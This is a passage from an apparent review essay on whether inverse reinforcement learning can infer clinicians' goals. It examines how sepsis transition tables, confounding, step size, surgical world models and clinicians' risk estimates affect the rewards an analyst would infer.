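Doctors don't try every dose on every kind of patient. In ICU-Sepsis only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of a living state and an action occurred more than 20 times, or about three actions per state. Choudhary and colleagues estimate transitions for those combinations alone. They fill in the other 15,587 by averaging over the set $\mathcal{A}(s)$ of common actions in the same state:

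$$p(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}(s)|} \sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}(s)} \hat T(s' \mid s,a') \quad \text{for a rare action } a$$

They intend this to rule out rare actions, since choosing one has the same effect as choosing a common action at random. That is reasonable for a benchmark. But IRL requires predicting what would happen under actions the expert avoids, and an algorithm given this table would predict the average outcome of the common actions.

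Suppose survival is worth 10 to the doctors. In some state they give the usual dose half the time and a very high dose 1% of the time, and every common dose leads to 80% survival. The log-odds of the usual dose over the high one are $\log(0.50/0.01)$, or about 3.9. Under the averaging rule the high dose also leads to 80% survival, so the analyst has to explain its rarity by a burden of 3.9, as if the doctors found it extremely unpleasant to give. If the high dose would actually cut survival to 41%, the loss in survival is also worth 3.9, so it explains the rarity completely and the burden is zero. Too few patients received the high dose to tell from the records which explanation is right.

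Lowering the threshold includes more actions, but it also makes their estimated effects depend more on chance. The AI Clinician excluded transitions seen fewer than five times. When Choudhary and colleagues rebuilt their benchmark with a threshold of 5 instead of 20, the best policy saved 96% of patients, compared with 77% survival in the actual records. They found 96% implausible and suspected that the policy exploited rare actions that happened to turn out well. This is easy to believe, because if six patients receive a treatment that makes no difference, and each has a 77% chance of surviving, all six will survive about one time in five.

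*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, November 2026) measured how much a policy's survival rate depends on the filled-in rows. The ICU-Sepsis software offers a second rule, under which any rare action leads straight to death. A policy that picks doses at random saves 78.0% of simulated patients under the averaging rule and 0.8% under the death rule. The doctors' policy falls from 78.2% to 41.6%, because almost half of the patients treated under it receive at least one rare action.

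Alif and colleagues proved that the death rule gives a lower bound on a policy's true value, if the rows for common actions are correct. The averaging rule gives an upper bound if rare actions are no better than the common ones they stand in for. They call a comparison certified when one policy's lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound. They then compared 50 policies on each of 50 simulated datasets, and looked at the pairs in which at least one policy could take a rare action:

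| Assumption about rare actions | Pairs certified |
|---|---|
| No better than the common actions | 46.3% |
| Up to a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit | 24.9% |
| None | 6.6% |

In a separate set of 19 policies, none was certain to beat the doctors without an assumption about rare actions.

Alif and colleagues tested the method on a sepsis simulator whose dynamics they knew exactly. When they used the true transition probabilities for common actions, none of the 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong. When they estimated those probabilities from 2,000 to 10,000 simulated hospital stays, 10.6% were wrong, and most of the wrong ones involved no rare actions. When they allowed for statistically valid margins of error in the estimates, the margins were so wide that the method certified no comparisons. A better rule for rare actions therefore wouldn't fix the problem of sampling error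 in common ones.

### Sicker patients get more treatment

More records would reduce sampling error, but they would not remove confounding, which arises when something influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Severity of illness does this constantly. Take 200 invented patients, half of them severely ill:

| Patients | Treated | Survival if treated | Untreated | Survival if untreated |
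|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 60% | 20 | 50% |
| Mild | 20 | 95% | 80 | 90% |
| All | 100 | 67% | 100 | 82% |

Treatment raises survival by 10 percentage points in severely ill patients and by 5 points in mildly ill ones. In the bottom row it appears to lower survival by 15 points, because most of the treated patients were already severely ill. An analyst whose records don't include severity sees only the bottom row.

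The effect on the inferred reward is worse than a misjudged size. Let survival be worth $B$ to a soft-optimal doctor and treatment carry a burden $c$, and let the doctor know the true benefits. With severity in the records, the log-odds of treating are about 1.39 for severe patients and −1.39 for mild ones, so

$$1.39 = 0.10B - c, \qquad -1.39 = 0.05B - c$$

The solution is $B \approx 55$ and $c \approx 4.2$, which describes a doctor who values survival highly and accepts some burden for it. If the model omits severity, it records only that the doctor treats half the patients, so the log-odds are zero and the equation becomes $0 = -0.15B - c$. Any positive value for survival then makes $c$ negative, which means the doctor seems to like giving a treatment that appears to lower survival.

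Actual records show the same pattern. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) reports higher mortality among MIMIC patients who received antibiotics, and attributes it to doctors giving antibiotics to patients with suspected sepsis or severe infection. *FlatASCEND* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) reports that a model trained on intensive care records predicted that insulin would raise blood glucose, presumably because doctors give insulin to patients whose glucose is already high. The model predicted the right direction for four of the ten known drug effects tested.

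The usual remedy is to compare patients who are equally ill according to the chart. In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) tried this for mechanical ventilation in three large intensive care databases, adjusting for age, sex, physiological signals and a standard severity score. In all three, ventilation still appeared to increase deaths among the patients who received it. Plečko and colleagues consider this almost certain evidence of confounders missing from the records, since doctors usually ventilate patients who can't breathe adequately without help.

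Plečko and colleagues suggest asking doctors about factors missing from the records. Such a factor can only have influenced the treatment if the doctor knew about it, perhaps from watching the patient struggle for breath. The analyst would therefore show a doctor pairs of patients whose records look alike, one treated and one not, and ask what explains the difference. So far, they have tested the idea on partly simulated data, using clinical notes in place of the doctors' knowledge.

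Confounding is also hard to notice, because a confounded table can reproduce the overall results exactly. The bottom row of the invented example predicts 67 survivors among the treated and 82 among the untreated, and the total of 149 is correct. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), who developed the AI Clinician, reported a similar check in reply to critics. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, they simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' own policy and obtained a mortality of 22.47%, against an actual 22.5%. The match shows that the table describes what happened under the doctors' usual care, but it can't show what would have happened under different doses, which IRL needs.

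### What else the chart omits

Unlike a state in a game, which contains everything that affects what happens next, a patient's recorded state is a set of measurements that may be hours old. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, give the example of a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago, which is poor evidence that the patient is stable now. Like many researchers, they fill gaps by carrying the last value forward. In their IRL study *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) fill them with a fitted model's predictions. Either way, some transitions in the table involve values that nobody measured.

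The record can also include information that the doctor didn't have at the time. Hospitals store a laboratory result under the time when the nurse drew the blood, so the AI Clinician's states included some results that the doctors hadn't yet received. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this makes the system look better informed than it would be on a ward. In IRL, it also misleads the analyst about motives, because a doctor who hasn't seen an alarming result may appear not to care about it.

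Grouping patients into states discards further information. Alif and colleagues tested the effect by removing diabetes from the recorded state in their simulator, which raised the share of wrong certified comparisons from 7.5% to 43.7%. When they removed glucose as well, the share was only 9.8%. The share therefore doesn't simply rise with the amount of missing information, and an analyst can't easily predict how much a particular omission will change it.

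The records may also omit the doctors' aim. Komorowski's team excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to maximise survival. The team identified these patients indirectly, as those who had received vasopressors, came off them at the end of the recorded period and died within a day. If this method misses any cases, an IRL algorithm will treat a decision to stop futile treatment as evidence of how much doctors value survival.

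### How long is a step?

Patients change continuously, so the analyst has to choose how long each time step lasts. The AI Clinician uses four-hour blocks. Within one block, a patient's blood pressure might collapse, the doctor might triple the vasopressor dose, and the pressure might recover. The AI Clinician's table would hold the average pressure and maximum dose for the block, but not the order of these events. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is coarse and describe it as a compromise between modelling rapid changes and having enough data in each block.

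Most later researchers kept the four-hour step anyway. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 studies, ten of which used only four-hour steps. The paper, published in November 2025, also reports what Sun and Tang believe is the first controlled comparison of step sizes. They processed the same 18,377 intensive care stays in steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours and trained treatment policies on each version with the same methods. They then tested every policy on data in all four step sizes, converting the doses where necessary.

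Sun and Tang estimated the survival rate under each policy by giving more weight to real patients whose treatment matched it. On hourly data, the estimates were 95.8% for the policy with 1-hour steps, 96.3% for 2-hour steps and 93.3% for 8-hour steps, compared with 94.1% for the doctors. The policy with 4-hour steps had the highest estimate, 97.6%, but they considered it too unreliable because its effective sample size was about 26 patients. On four-hour data, the estimates for all four policies were between 94.4% and 94.9%.

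Sun and Tang conclude that 1-hour and 2-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall, but the evidence is modest. The margins of error overlap, and even the 1-hour policy's score on hourly data was effectively based on about 48 patients. The ranking also changed when they used a neural network to model the doctors' behaviour during training. The study compared policies rather than the accuracy of transition tables, so it doesn't show which step size would suit IRL. It does show that the choice of step size, which many researchers took from earlier work, can change the results.

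The step length also changes the effect of the discount factor, which applies once per step. With a factor of 0.99, a reward one day away keeps 94% of its value in four-hour steps but only 79% in one-hour steps. An analyst who shortens the steps without adjusting the factor is therefore modelling a doctor who gives less weight to later outcomes. Skalse and Abate show that a wrong discount factor can distort the inferred reward, just as wrong dynamics can.

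### Other hospitals and later years

A transition table from one hospital may not hold at another, because it reflects the first hospital's other habits. Anything doctors do that isn't on the list of actions becomes part of the dynamics. The AI Clinician's actions cover fluids and vasopressors but not antibiotics, ventilation or surgery. If doctors start giving antibiotics earlier, the same dose of fluid in the same recorded state will lead to different outcomes. The MIMIC-III data end in 2012, and Choudhary and colleagues caution that policies learned from them may do worse as treatment standards change.

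Sainsbury and colleagues trained their model on a newer version of the Boston records, then tested it unchanged on data from 208 other hospitals. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which 1 is perfect, rose from 6.3 to 776. About half an hour of further training on the other hospitals' records reduced it to 27.4.

Most of the increase came from differences in what hospitals record. Diagnoses made up 1.5% of the entries in the Boston data and 18.1% elsewhere. So the result isn't evidence that patients' bodies respond differently in other hospitals, but it creates a similar practical problem because the analyst sees patients only through their records. Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different labels for prescriptions of a single vasopressor, norepinephrine, in the multi-hospital database they used for testing.

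### Responses that are well understood

Not every table has to come from counting. Pharmacologists can often predict the concentration of a drug from a short equation. In the simplest model, a dose $D$ spreads through a volume $V$, and the body removes a constant fraction of what remains in each unit of time:

$$C(t) = \frac{D}{V}\,e^{-kt}$$

If the drug's half-life is four hours, half of it is left after four hours and a quarter after eight. The values of $V$ and $k$ vary between patients, but a few blood tests can narrow them down. For decisions about keeping a drug's concentration within a safe range, this model describes the transitions almost as well as written rules describe a game. It doesn't describe how a given concentration affects the patient.

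Models of glucose and insulin go one step further, from the drug to its effect. The classic "minimal model" has two equations:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -(p_1 + X)\,G + p_1 G_b, \qquad \frac{dX}{dt} = -p_2 X + p_3 (I - I_b)$$

$G$ is blood glucose, $I$ is insulin, $X$ is insulin's delayed action, and $G_b$ and $I_b$ are the resting levels of glucose and insulin. Because $p_3$ is positive, extra insulin always lowers glucose. Physiologists built this direction into the equations based on experiments, so the model can't get it backwards, which is the error that Sainsbury and colleagues' model learned from hospital records.

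Researchers have extended such equations into simulators with many virtual patients. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted one, from the Universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal trials of some insulin treatments. An analyst can reset a virtual patient and try thousands of doses without hurting anyone. If a physician's goals concern glucose levels over the next few hours, such a simulator satisfies most of the conditions that games do. It is less useful for goals such as preventing kidney damage over 20 years, and a real patient's response also changes with meals, exercise and illness.

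Sepsis is harder to model because it involves many organs at once. Choudhary and colleagues cite a 2022 attempt by Nanayakkara and colleagues to combine a mechanistic model of the heart and circulation with reinforcement learning. Such a model can predict how blood pressure responds to a vasopressor, but predicting survival from blood pressure also requires evidence from observing patients.

Randomised trials provide the most reliable evidence of this kind because they assign treatment at random, so severity can't influence who receives it. If a trial treated a random half of the severe patients and a random half of the mild ones in the invented example, survival would be 77.5% with treatment and 70% without it. With that benefit of 7.5 points, the doctor who treats half of all patients satisfies $0 = 0.075B - c$. The burden is positive again, and its ratio to the value of survival matches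 the one inferred when severity was in the records. This match depends on the symmetry of the example, but the trial would show the correct direction of the effect even without that symmetry.

A trial usually compares two or three options and reports an average effect on a final outcome, whereas a transition table must list the next state for each of 25 actions in more than 700 states. Even the averages can be uninformative or surprising. Komorowski and colleagues note that trials found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets in sepsis, and that treatments which improved short-term measurements such as urine output sometimes led to worse survival. The AI Clinician's table covers two treatments, fluids and vasopressors, and *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the balance between them as still under debate.

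Knowledge also varies between drugs for the same disease. According to *TECM* (2025), the response of sepsis patients to antibiotics is relatively clear, but doctors still disagree about whether heparin, first used for sepsis in 1966, is safe and effective. Where a trial result exists, an analyst can compare it with the table. If the records suggest that a treatment is harmful but a trial in similar patients found that it helps, confounding is the most likely explanation, and a reward inferred from that table would misrepresent the doctors' goals.

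## Is the response of tissue and patient known in surgery?

Surgeons face two decision problems with different dynamics. During an operation, they decide from second to second how to move their instruments. Engineers know how the instruments move, but existing models predict the tissue's response only roughly. Before the operation, the surgeon and patient decide whether to operate and which procedure to use. The results take weeks or years to appear and, like the effects of a drug, depend on the whole patient.

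### What a robot's joints determine

In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and controls instruments mounted on jointed arms. The robot records the angles of its joints, and geometry converts them into the position of any point on an instrument. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KineState-SWAM*, use essentially this formula:

$$p = T_{\text{camera}\leftarrow\text{base}}\; T_{\text{base}\leftarrow\text{part}}(q)\; \bar p$$

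Here $\bar p$ is the point's fixed position on one rigid part of the instrument, and $q$ is the set of joint angles. The matrix next to $\bar p$ locates that part relative to the robot's base, and the other matrix converts the result to the camera's view. An analyst can use this formula to work out where an instrument would have gone under any movement, including movements that no surgeon makes, but can't use hospital charts to work out how patients would have responded to drug doses that physicians don't give.

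The formula is less exact on a real machine. Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, point out that cables drive many surgical robots and that the arms vary from one robot to another. But the resulting errors are small compared with the uncertainty about tissue. Zhou and colleagues have no formula for how tissue responds, so they infer it from the current image and the instruments' actions so far.

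An analyst who models only the instruments will misread what surgeons want. Suppose that a surgeon can free a piece of tissue with a fast pull or a slow one. The slow pull costs $t$ in lost time. The fast pull tears the tissue with probability $p$, and a tear costs $L$. If a soft-optimal surgeon pulls slowly 88% of the time, the log-odds are about 2, so

$$2 = pL - t$$

If the risk $p$ of a tear is 5% and the penalty for a tear is 100, $t$ is 3, so the surgeon dislikes the delay but accepts it for safety. If the model leaves out the tissue, $p$ is zero and $t$ is −2, so the surgeon seems to enjoy working slowly.

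### Rewards from hand movements

In an early study, *A Function Approximation Method for Model-based High-Dimensional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Burdick (2017) used such a model to score the skill of people operating a da Vinci surgical robot. Their data were recordings of three practice tasks (knot tying, needle passing and suturing) by operators ranging from novices to experts.

Their state was a list of 38 numbers giving the positions and velocities of the robot's manipulators. It did not include the needle, thread or tissue. They assumed that an operator's actions change the manipulators' acceleration, grouped the recorded accelerations into 10,000 actions, and then computed the transitions from the laws of motion.

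With so many states and actions, solving the planning problem afresh for every candidate reward would take too long. Li and Burdick instead fitted a single function $f(s)$, which stands for the reward in a state plus the discounted value of what follows. They could then read off the reward directly:

$$r(s) = f(s) - \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, f(s')$$

The maximum is taken over all actions, so the method needs the result of each one, though only in states that the operators visited. Li and Burdick call the known transition model their main limitation. They also assume that the transitions stay the same, which is reasonable for the robot itself, since novices and experts use the same one.

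They trained the model on the experts and tested it on everyone else. Its errors were lower for experienced operators than for novices, so it could help to grade trainees. This result is much weaker evidence of what surgeons value. A novice's odd movement might come from a different aim, a wrong idea of how the robot responds, or an unsteady hand, and the model can't distinguish these causes. It also can't distinguish an operator who likes moving backwards from one who is going back for a dropped needle.

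### A reward for cutting, learned without cutting

In *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024) included the tissue's shape in the state, but none of its other properties. Electrocautery burns through tissue with an electrically heated tool. In their task, a robot had to find the point where a flap of tissue was attached to a surface and cut the flap there. The robot received a three-dimensional image of the scene from one side, so it had to infer the hidden attachment point from how the lifted flap hung.

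Their method learns from pairs of imperfect attempts, each with a label saying which is better. It looks for a reward $R$ that makes the labels likely, where the probability of preferring attempt $j$ to attempt $i$ is

$$\frac{\exp \sum_{o \in j} R(o)}{\exp \sum_{o \in i} R(o) + \exp \sum_{o \in j} R(o)}$$

and $o$ runs over the observations in an attempt. There are no transition probabilities in this step, because it compares attempts that have already happened. The dynamics come in afterwards, when the robot practises to maximise the reward. Karimi and colleagues ran 450 simulated robots in parallel for this. Their simulator couldn't cut, so they counted the flap as free once the tool reached the attachment point.

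The trained robot succeeded in about 80% of simulated attempts, compared with almost 90% for a robot trained on the true reward. Karimi and colleagues wrote the true reward themselves, as a formula that gives higher values closer to the attachment point. They used it to rank attempts from a deliberately unreliable motion planner. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a known goal, but no surgeon supplied the attempts or the rankings.

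The system was then tested on a real robot with pieces of cow muscle and succeeded in five of seven trials. The learned policy brought the tool to the attachment point, and a scripted side-to-side motion did the cutting, so even the successful trials provide little evidence about whether the model could predict the effect of burning tissue. In the two failures, the tool stopped just short of the attachment point. The system had encoded the images of the flap badly, probably because real tissue looked different from the simulated tissue.

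Flexible instruments are harder to model than rigid ones. A catheter bends against the vessel wall, so the position of its tip depends on the patient's anatomy as well as the surgeon's hand movements. *DINO-CVA* (2025) describes studies that used IRL for steering catheters, including in thrombectomy, which removes a clot from a blocked artery.

### Predicting a surgeon's next action

In *When Imitation Learning outperforms Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Action Planning*, Boels, Robertshaw and colleagues (2025) used CholecT50, a dataset of 50 videos of real keyhole gallbladder removals. Labels in each frame identify the instrument, its action and the tissue it acts on, with 100 possible combinations. The team trained models on 40 of the videos to recognise the current action and predict the following ones, then tested them on the other ten.

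Their main model, DARIL, simply imitates the surgeons. They compared it with three variants that added reinforcement learning. One practised inside a world model, which is a simulator learned from data, and another learned directly from the videos. The third used maximum entropy IRL to infer a reward from the surgeons' actions, with artificial deviations from those actions as bad examples. The scores are mean average precision, which is 100% for a model that identifies every action perfectly:

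| Method | Current action | 1 second ahead | 5 seconds ahead | 10 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARIL (imitation) | 34.6% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 29.2% |
| With inverse RL | 33.1% | 32.1% | 29.6% | 28.1% |
| With RL on video | 33.2% | 22.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% |
| With RL in a world model | 33.1% | 14.0% | 9.1% | 3.1% |

Boels and colleagues argue that the test favours imitation. It measures agreement with what the surgeon did, so a policy that operated differently but equally well would score lower.

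This explains less of the result than it seems to. Boels and colleagues rewarded the reinforcement learning policies for resembling the surgeons' actions, so the training objective was nearly the same as what the test measured. The world-model variant also lost more than half its score within one second, and a surgeon in the middle of a cut has few good alternatives in that time. Other problems that Boels and colleagues list, such as sparse rewards, a poor representation of the state and overfitting to a small number of videos, are more likely causes of such a large drop.

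The metric could explain the 1.1-point difference between the IRL variant and DARIL at 10 seconds, but so could chance, because there were only ten test operations. Finding out would require asking surgeons to judge the alternative actions or comparing those actions with patients' outcomes. Boels and colleagues had no outcome data, so their IRL reward measures how much an action resembles a surgeon's rather than what the surgeon was trying to achieve for the patient.

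### Simulating tissue from equations

To infer more than resemblance, an analyst needs to predict how tissue would respond to other actions. Physics simulators compute this from equations. Many divide the tissue into small elements and calculate how forces deform each one, so someone must specify the tissue's stiffness and other material properties. Zbinden and colleagues say that even advanced simulators lack realistic models of tissue made of several materials. In *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (2026), Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues add that bleeding, smoke from cautery and wet, shiny surfaces are also hard to simulate. Liquid can be simulated in simple cases. *Learning Autonomous Surgical Irrigation and Suction with the da Vinci Research Kit* (2024) represents it as particles and rewards a robot for each one it removes.

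*Contact-Stable Deformable Tissue Simulation Using Implicit Integration and Live-Pose Grasp Constraints* (September 2026) compares a simulator's predictions with six occasions when a real instrument grasped an appendix and lifted it by 11 to 38 millimetres. The predictions for points along the appendix were off by 11.8 millimetres. Assuming that nothing moved gave an error of 14.2 millimetres, and assuming that every point moved exactly as far as the grasper gave 5.9 millimetres, half the simulator's error. The simulated appendix bent too much near the grasper and too little elsewhere.

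One remedy is to keep correcting the simulator with observations as it runs. *Observation-Referenced Tissue Deformation Forecasting with Tool-Driven and Residual Dynamics* (2026) uses simulation only to predict how the tissue will change from its latest observed shape, which removes any constant error in position. An analyst with a video of an operation could do the same at each frame. But the video doesn't show how the tissue would have responded to a different action, so the analyst can't use it to correct the simulator's predictions from that action onward.

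Simulators are more accurate for rigid objects. In *SimRetract* (2026), a robot takes over a retractor, the metal tool that holds a wound open. One control policy grasped the retractor in 80% of simulated attempts and 74% of real ones, and another grasped it in 52% of simulated attempts and 48% of real ones. The first policy kept hold of it in only 54% of real attempts, and the second in only 16%.

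### Simulating tissue from recordings

Other researchers learn the tissue's response from data. In an early example, *Autonomous Tissue Manipulation via Surgical Robot Using Learning Based Model Predictive Control* (2019), Shin, Ferguson and colleagues wrote that tissue is hard for robots to manipulate partly because there is no predictive model of it. They trained a small neural network to predict how four marked points would move when two robot arms pulled on the edges. They could first train the network on human demonstrations, but if these all aimed at one arrangement of the points, the robot could reach only slightly different arrangements without further exploration. In the experiment with a physical robot, the arms pulled on a sheet of latex.

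Current surgical world models generate video. Cosmos-Surg-dVRK, which Zbinden and colleagues built by adapting a general video model from Nvidia, runs in a loop:

1. Start with a real image from the robot's camera.
2. Show the image to the policy that controls the robot, which proposes a series of movements.
3. Generate the next 12 frames of video that those movements would produce.
4. Show the last generated frame to the policy, and repeat until the attempt ends.
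5. Have a person or a trained classifier label the video as a success or a failure.

The model learns how tissue and thread behave from recordings, so nobody has to specify how stiff anything is. Zbinden and colleagues used recordings of about 13 hours of work on artificial pads for practising stitches and about 18 hours of gallbladder surgery on organs from dead pigs.

Gamazo Tejero and colleagues made a faster system, Cosmos-H-Dreams. It generates about 160 frames per second, so a person at a surgical console can steer it live. To reach this speed, they trained a copy of a slower model to turn random noise into video in two steps instead of 35. The copy loses some accuracy.

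### Simulated success and real success

Both teams checked their simulators against a real da Vinci research robot, using six control policies and four suturing tasks. Zbinden and colleagues gave each policy ten real attempts at each task. The table shows the correlation between simulated and real success rates, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none:

| Task | Cosmos-Surg-dVRK, labelled by people | Cosmos-Surg-dVRK, labelled by classifier | Cosmos-H-Dreams, labelled by classifier |
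|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a needle | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Passing a needle through the pad | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Handing over a needle | 0.47 | 0.66 | −0.39 |
| Tying a knot | 0.84 | 0.73 | −0.24 |
| All tasks together | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Average error in success rate | +14 points | +15 points | −12 points |

The figure for each task is imprecise because it is based on only six policies. Even so, Cosmos-H-Dreams clearly has trouble with handovers and knots, where policies that did better in simulation tended to do worse in reality. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues attribute this to thin, overlapping structures. When a thread crosses over itself, the fast model may generate the wrong shape. The problem doesn't show in the overall correlation of 0.70, probably because that figure also reflects differences in difficulty between tasks.

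These correlations are high enough to help an engineer choose which policy to try on the robot. IRL also needs accurate probabilities, because the inferred reward depends on them. Cosmos-Surg-dVRK sometimes shows a needle snapping into a gripper that has missed it, and it overestimates success by 14 or 15 percentage points. In the example of the two pulls, a simulator that put the risk of a tear at 2% instead of 5% would make $t$ zero, and the surgeon would seem not to mind delay.

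Training on recordings of failed attempts helps to reduce this bias. A version that Zbinden and colleagues trained only on successful attempts overestimated success by 32.5 points. Researchers can fail on purpose as often as they like on a suture pad, but surgeons operating on patients try hard to avoid the tears and bleeding that a model would need in its training data. Analysts of intensive care records face the same lack of data on rarely used doses.

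Zbinden and colleagues also tried three steps of gallbladder removal on pig organs: placing the first clip, placing the third and cutting the duct. The policy succeeded in eight of nine simulated trials and seven of nine real ones. They describe the result as exploratory, which is appropriate for so few trials.

### Does the tissue respond correctly?

A generated video can look convincing even if the tissue in it behaves wrongly. *SurgVista* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores instruments and tissue separately, by tracking points on each and comparing their paths with those in the real video. Over 80 frames, its model scored 45.8 out of 100 for instruments and 41.7 for tissue. Over 800 frames, the scores fell to 27.1 and 24.2, because each generated clip builds on the errors in the one before. A competing model moved the instruments fairly accurately while the tissue around them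 stayed almost still. Pan and colleagues report that their model still handles large deformations poorly.

*From Actions to Reactions* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds the difference between instruments and tissue into its model, SurgReact, which first predicts where the instruments will be, then how the tissue will react to them, and then what the scene will look like. On animal tissue outside the body, SurgReact scored 47.8 for tissue over about five seconds, compared with 42.7 for the model from which Cosmos-H-Dreams was developed. In a separate test, a version that predicted the whole scene in one step made errors about 40% larger around the point of contact.

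Most of these scores measure how well a model predicts the result of the action the surgeon took. IRL also requires predictions for the actions the surgeon rejected. Zhou and colleagues generated videos of one scene with the tissue pulled in three different directions, and it moved differently in each, but there was no real video to compare them with. The trials on real robots come closer to a proper test, because the policies made mistakes that a surgeon wouldn't.

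The assumption of known dynamics holds about as well for rigid instruments moving through free space as it does in many games. Once the instruments touch tissue, the surgeon probably has a better model of the dynamics than the analyst. The surgeon sees the tissue respond within a second, can correct the movement at once and may have made the same movement thousands of times. With a hand-held instrument, the surgeon also feels resistance, which video doesn't record. In this decision problem, the surgeon's beliefs about the dynamics may well be close to the real ones, and the weak point is the analyst's model.

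### What a suture pad leaves out

A suture pad doesn't bleed, breathe or have scars from an earlier operation, and one pad is much like another. Organs from dead animals are more realistic. *Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Surgical Robotic Exposure Task on Deformable Tissues* (2026) describes pig liver as complex in shape and uneven in composition. But blood no longer flows through these organs. *SurgVIL* (2026) tests robots on pig organs, on abnormal gallbladders and on chicken breast with fake blood. The fake blood makes the scene look more like surgery, but the meat still doesn't bleed when the robot cuts it. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues have not yet validated their simulator on operations in patients.

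Bench tasks also end too early. Suturing counts as a success once the needle has gone through and the knot is tied, but a surgeon cares whether the wound leaks a week later. If an analyst applies IRL to the stitching alone, surgeons will appear to value tight stitches for their own sake. The inferred reward for tightness then contains the surgeon's forecast of how the patient will heal, so a model that stops at the end of the operation still depends on the patient's dynamics.

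### Deciding whether to operate

Whether a patient with occasional pain should have their gallbladder removed depends on how they would fare over the following years with and without the operation. Even a perfect model of how a gallbladder tears wouldn't predict that.

The choice of whether to operate is easier to model than intensive care in one respect, because many patients face it only once. The analyst needs the probability of each outcome under two or three options, rather than a table of transition probabilities for 25 doses in 700 states. A randomised trial that compares operating with waiting estimates these probabilities. However, its estimates are averages for the patients who took part, who may be healthier or younger than the patients whose surgeons the analyst is studying.

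Without a trial, the analyst has to rely on records, and confounding returns. In intensive care it makes treatment look worse than it is, because the sickest patients get the most. Surgeons often turn down patients who are too frail for an operation, which makes surgery look better than it is. Take 200 invented patients:

| Patients | Operated on | Good outcome | Not operated on | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
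| Fit | 80 | 90% | 20 | 80% |
| Frail | 20 | 50% | 80 | 55% |
| All | 100 | 82% | 100 | 60% |

The operation helps fit patients by 10 percentage points and harms frail ones by 5, but in the bottom row it seems to help by 22. Let a good outcome be worth $B$ to a soft-optimal surgeon who knows the true effects, and let operating carry a burden $c$. With frailty in the records, the equations are

$$1.39 = 0.10B - c, \qquad -1.39 = -0.05B - c$$

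so $B$ is about 18.5 and $c$ about 0.46. An analyst who can't see frailty finds a surgeon who operates on half of all patients despite an apparent benefit of 22 points. If the analyst keeps $B$ at 18.5, $c$ comes out at about 4.1, nine times too high. A surgeon who was sensibly protecting frail patients now looks reluctant to operate.

The discount factor also has more influence here than in decisions about instruments. An operation brings pain and risk immediately, while its benefit may come years later. With a yearly factor of 0.97, a benefit five years away keeps 86% of its value, but with 0.90 it keeps 59%. An analyst who assumes 0.90 for surgeons who use 0.97 will undervalue the benefit and therefore conclude that the surgeons mind the pain and risk less than they do.

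The probability of each outcome also depends on who operates. A surgeon who rarely performs a difficult procedure may get worse results than the hospital's average, and may decline to do it because of that. An analyst using the average would think the operation worthwhile and attribute the surgeon's decision to the surgeon's values. The patient also has a say, so a decision not to operate may reflect the patient's fear of surgery rather than the surgeon's preferences.

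The dynamics of the decision to operate are therefore known only where a good trial covers similar patients and surgeons with similar results. Elsewhere the analyst faces the same problem as with sepsis, with fewer options to model but a much longer wait for the outcome. Surgeons see at once whether tissue has torn, but they also wait much longer to learn how a patient fares after an operation, and they may never learn how a patient they turned down would have done. Their beliefs about operating may therefore be less accurate than their beliefs about tissue.

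## Do physicians and surgeons predict outcomes correctly themselves?

When researchers ask clinicians for numerical estimates of outcomes, the answers are often far from the evidence. These errors are a problem for standard IRL, which assumes that clinicians plan with the real dynamics. Most of the direct research on clinicians' estimates concerns common drugs and the risks of surgery.

### What physicians expect from common drugs

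Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients*, surveyed 542 clinicians in American primary care, of whom 89% were physicians and about half were still in training. The clinicians read descriptions of four invented patients and estimated each one's risk of a bad outcome without treatment. They also said what they would tell the patient about the chance that a drug would prevent it. A panel of physicians derived the correct ranges from trials, reviews and risk calculators.

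| Drug and outcome | Risk without the drug: median answer | Risk without the drug: evidence | Chance that the drug prevents it: median answer | Chance that the drug prevents it: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin for an irregular heartbeat; stroke within a year | 5% | 0.4–2% | 50% | 0.2–1% |
| Drugs for mildly high blood pressure; heart attack, stroke or similar event within 5 years | 10% | 3–12% | 30% | 0–3.3% |
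| Bisphosphonate for weak bones; hip fracture within 5 years | 10% | 0.3–1% | 40% | 0.1–0.4% |
| Statin for mildly high cholesterol; heart attack, stroke or similar event within 5 years | 10% | 2–5% | 20% | 0.3–2% |

The two median answers for warfarin can't both be literally true, because a drug can't prevent a stroke in 50% of patients if only 5% would have one. For each drug, 60% to 70% of the clinicians gave answers that conflict in this way. Morgan and colleagues suggest that many were thinking of the relative risk reduction, the share of bad outcomes a drug prevents. On that reading, the median answers imply that warfarin lowers the risk of stroke from 5% to 2.5%, a benefit of 2.5 percentage points. The same calculation gives 3 points for the blood pressure drugs, 4 for the bisphosphonate and 2 for the statin.

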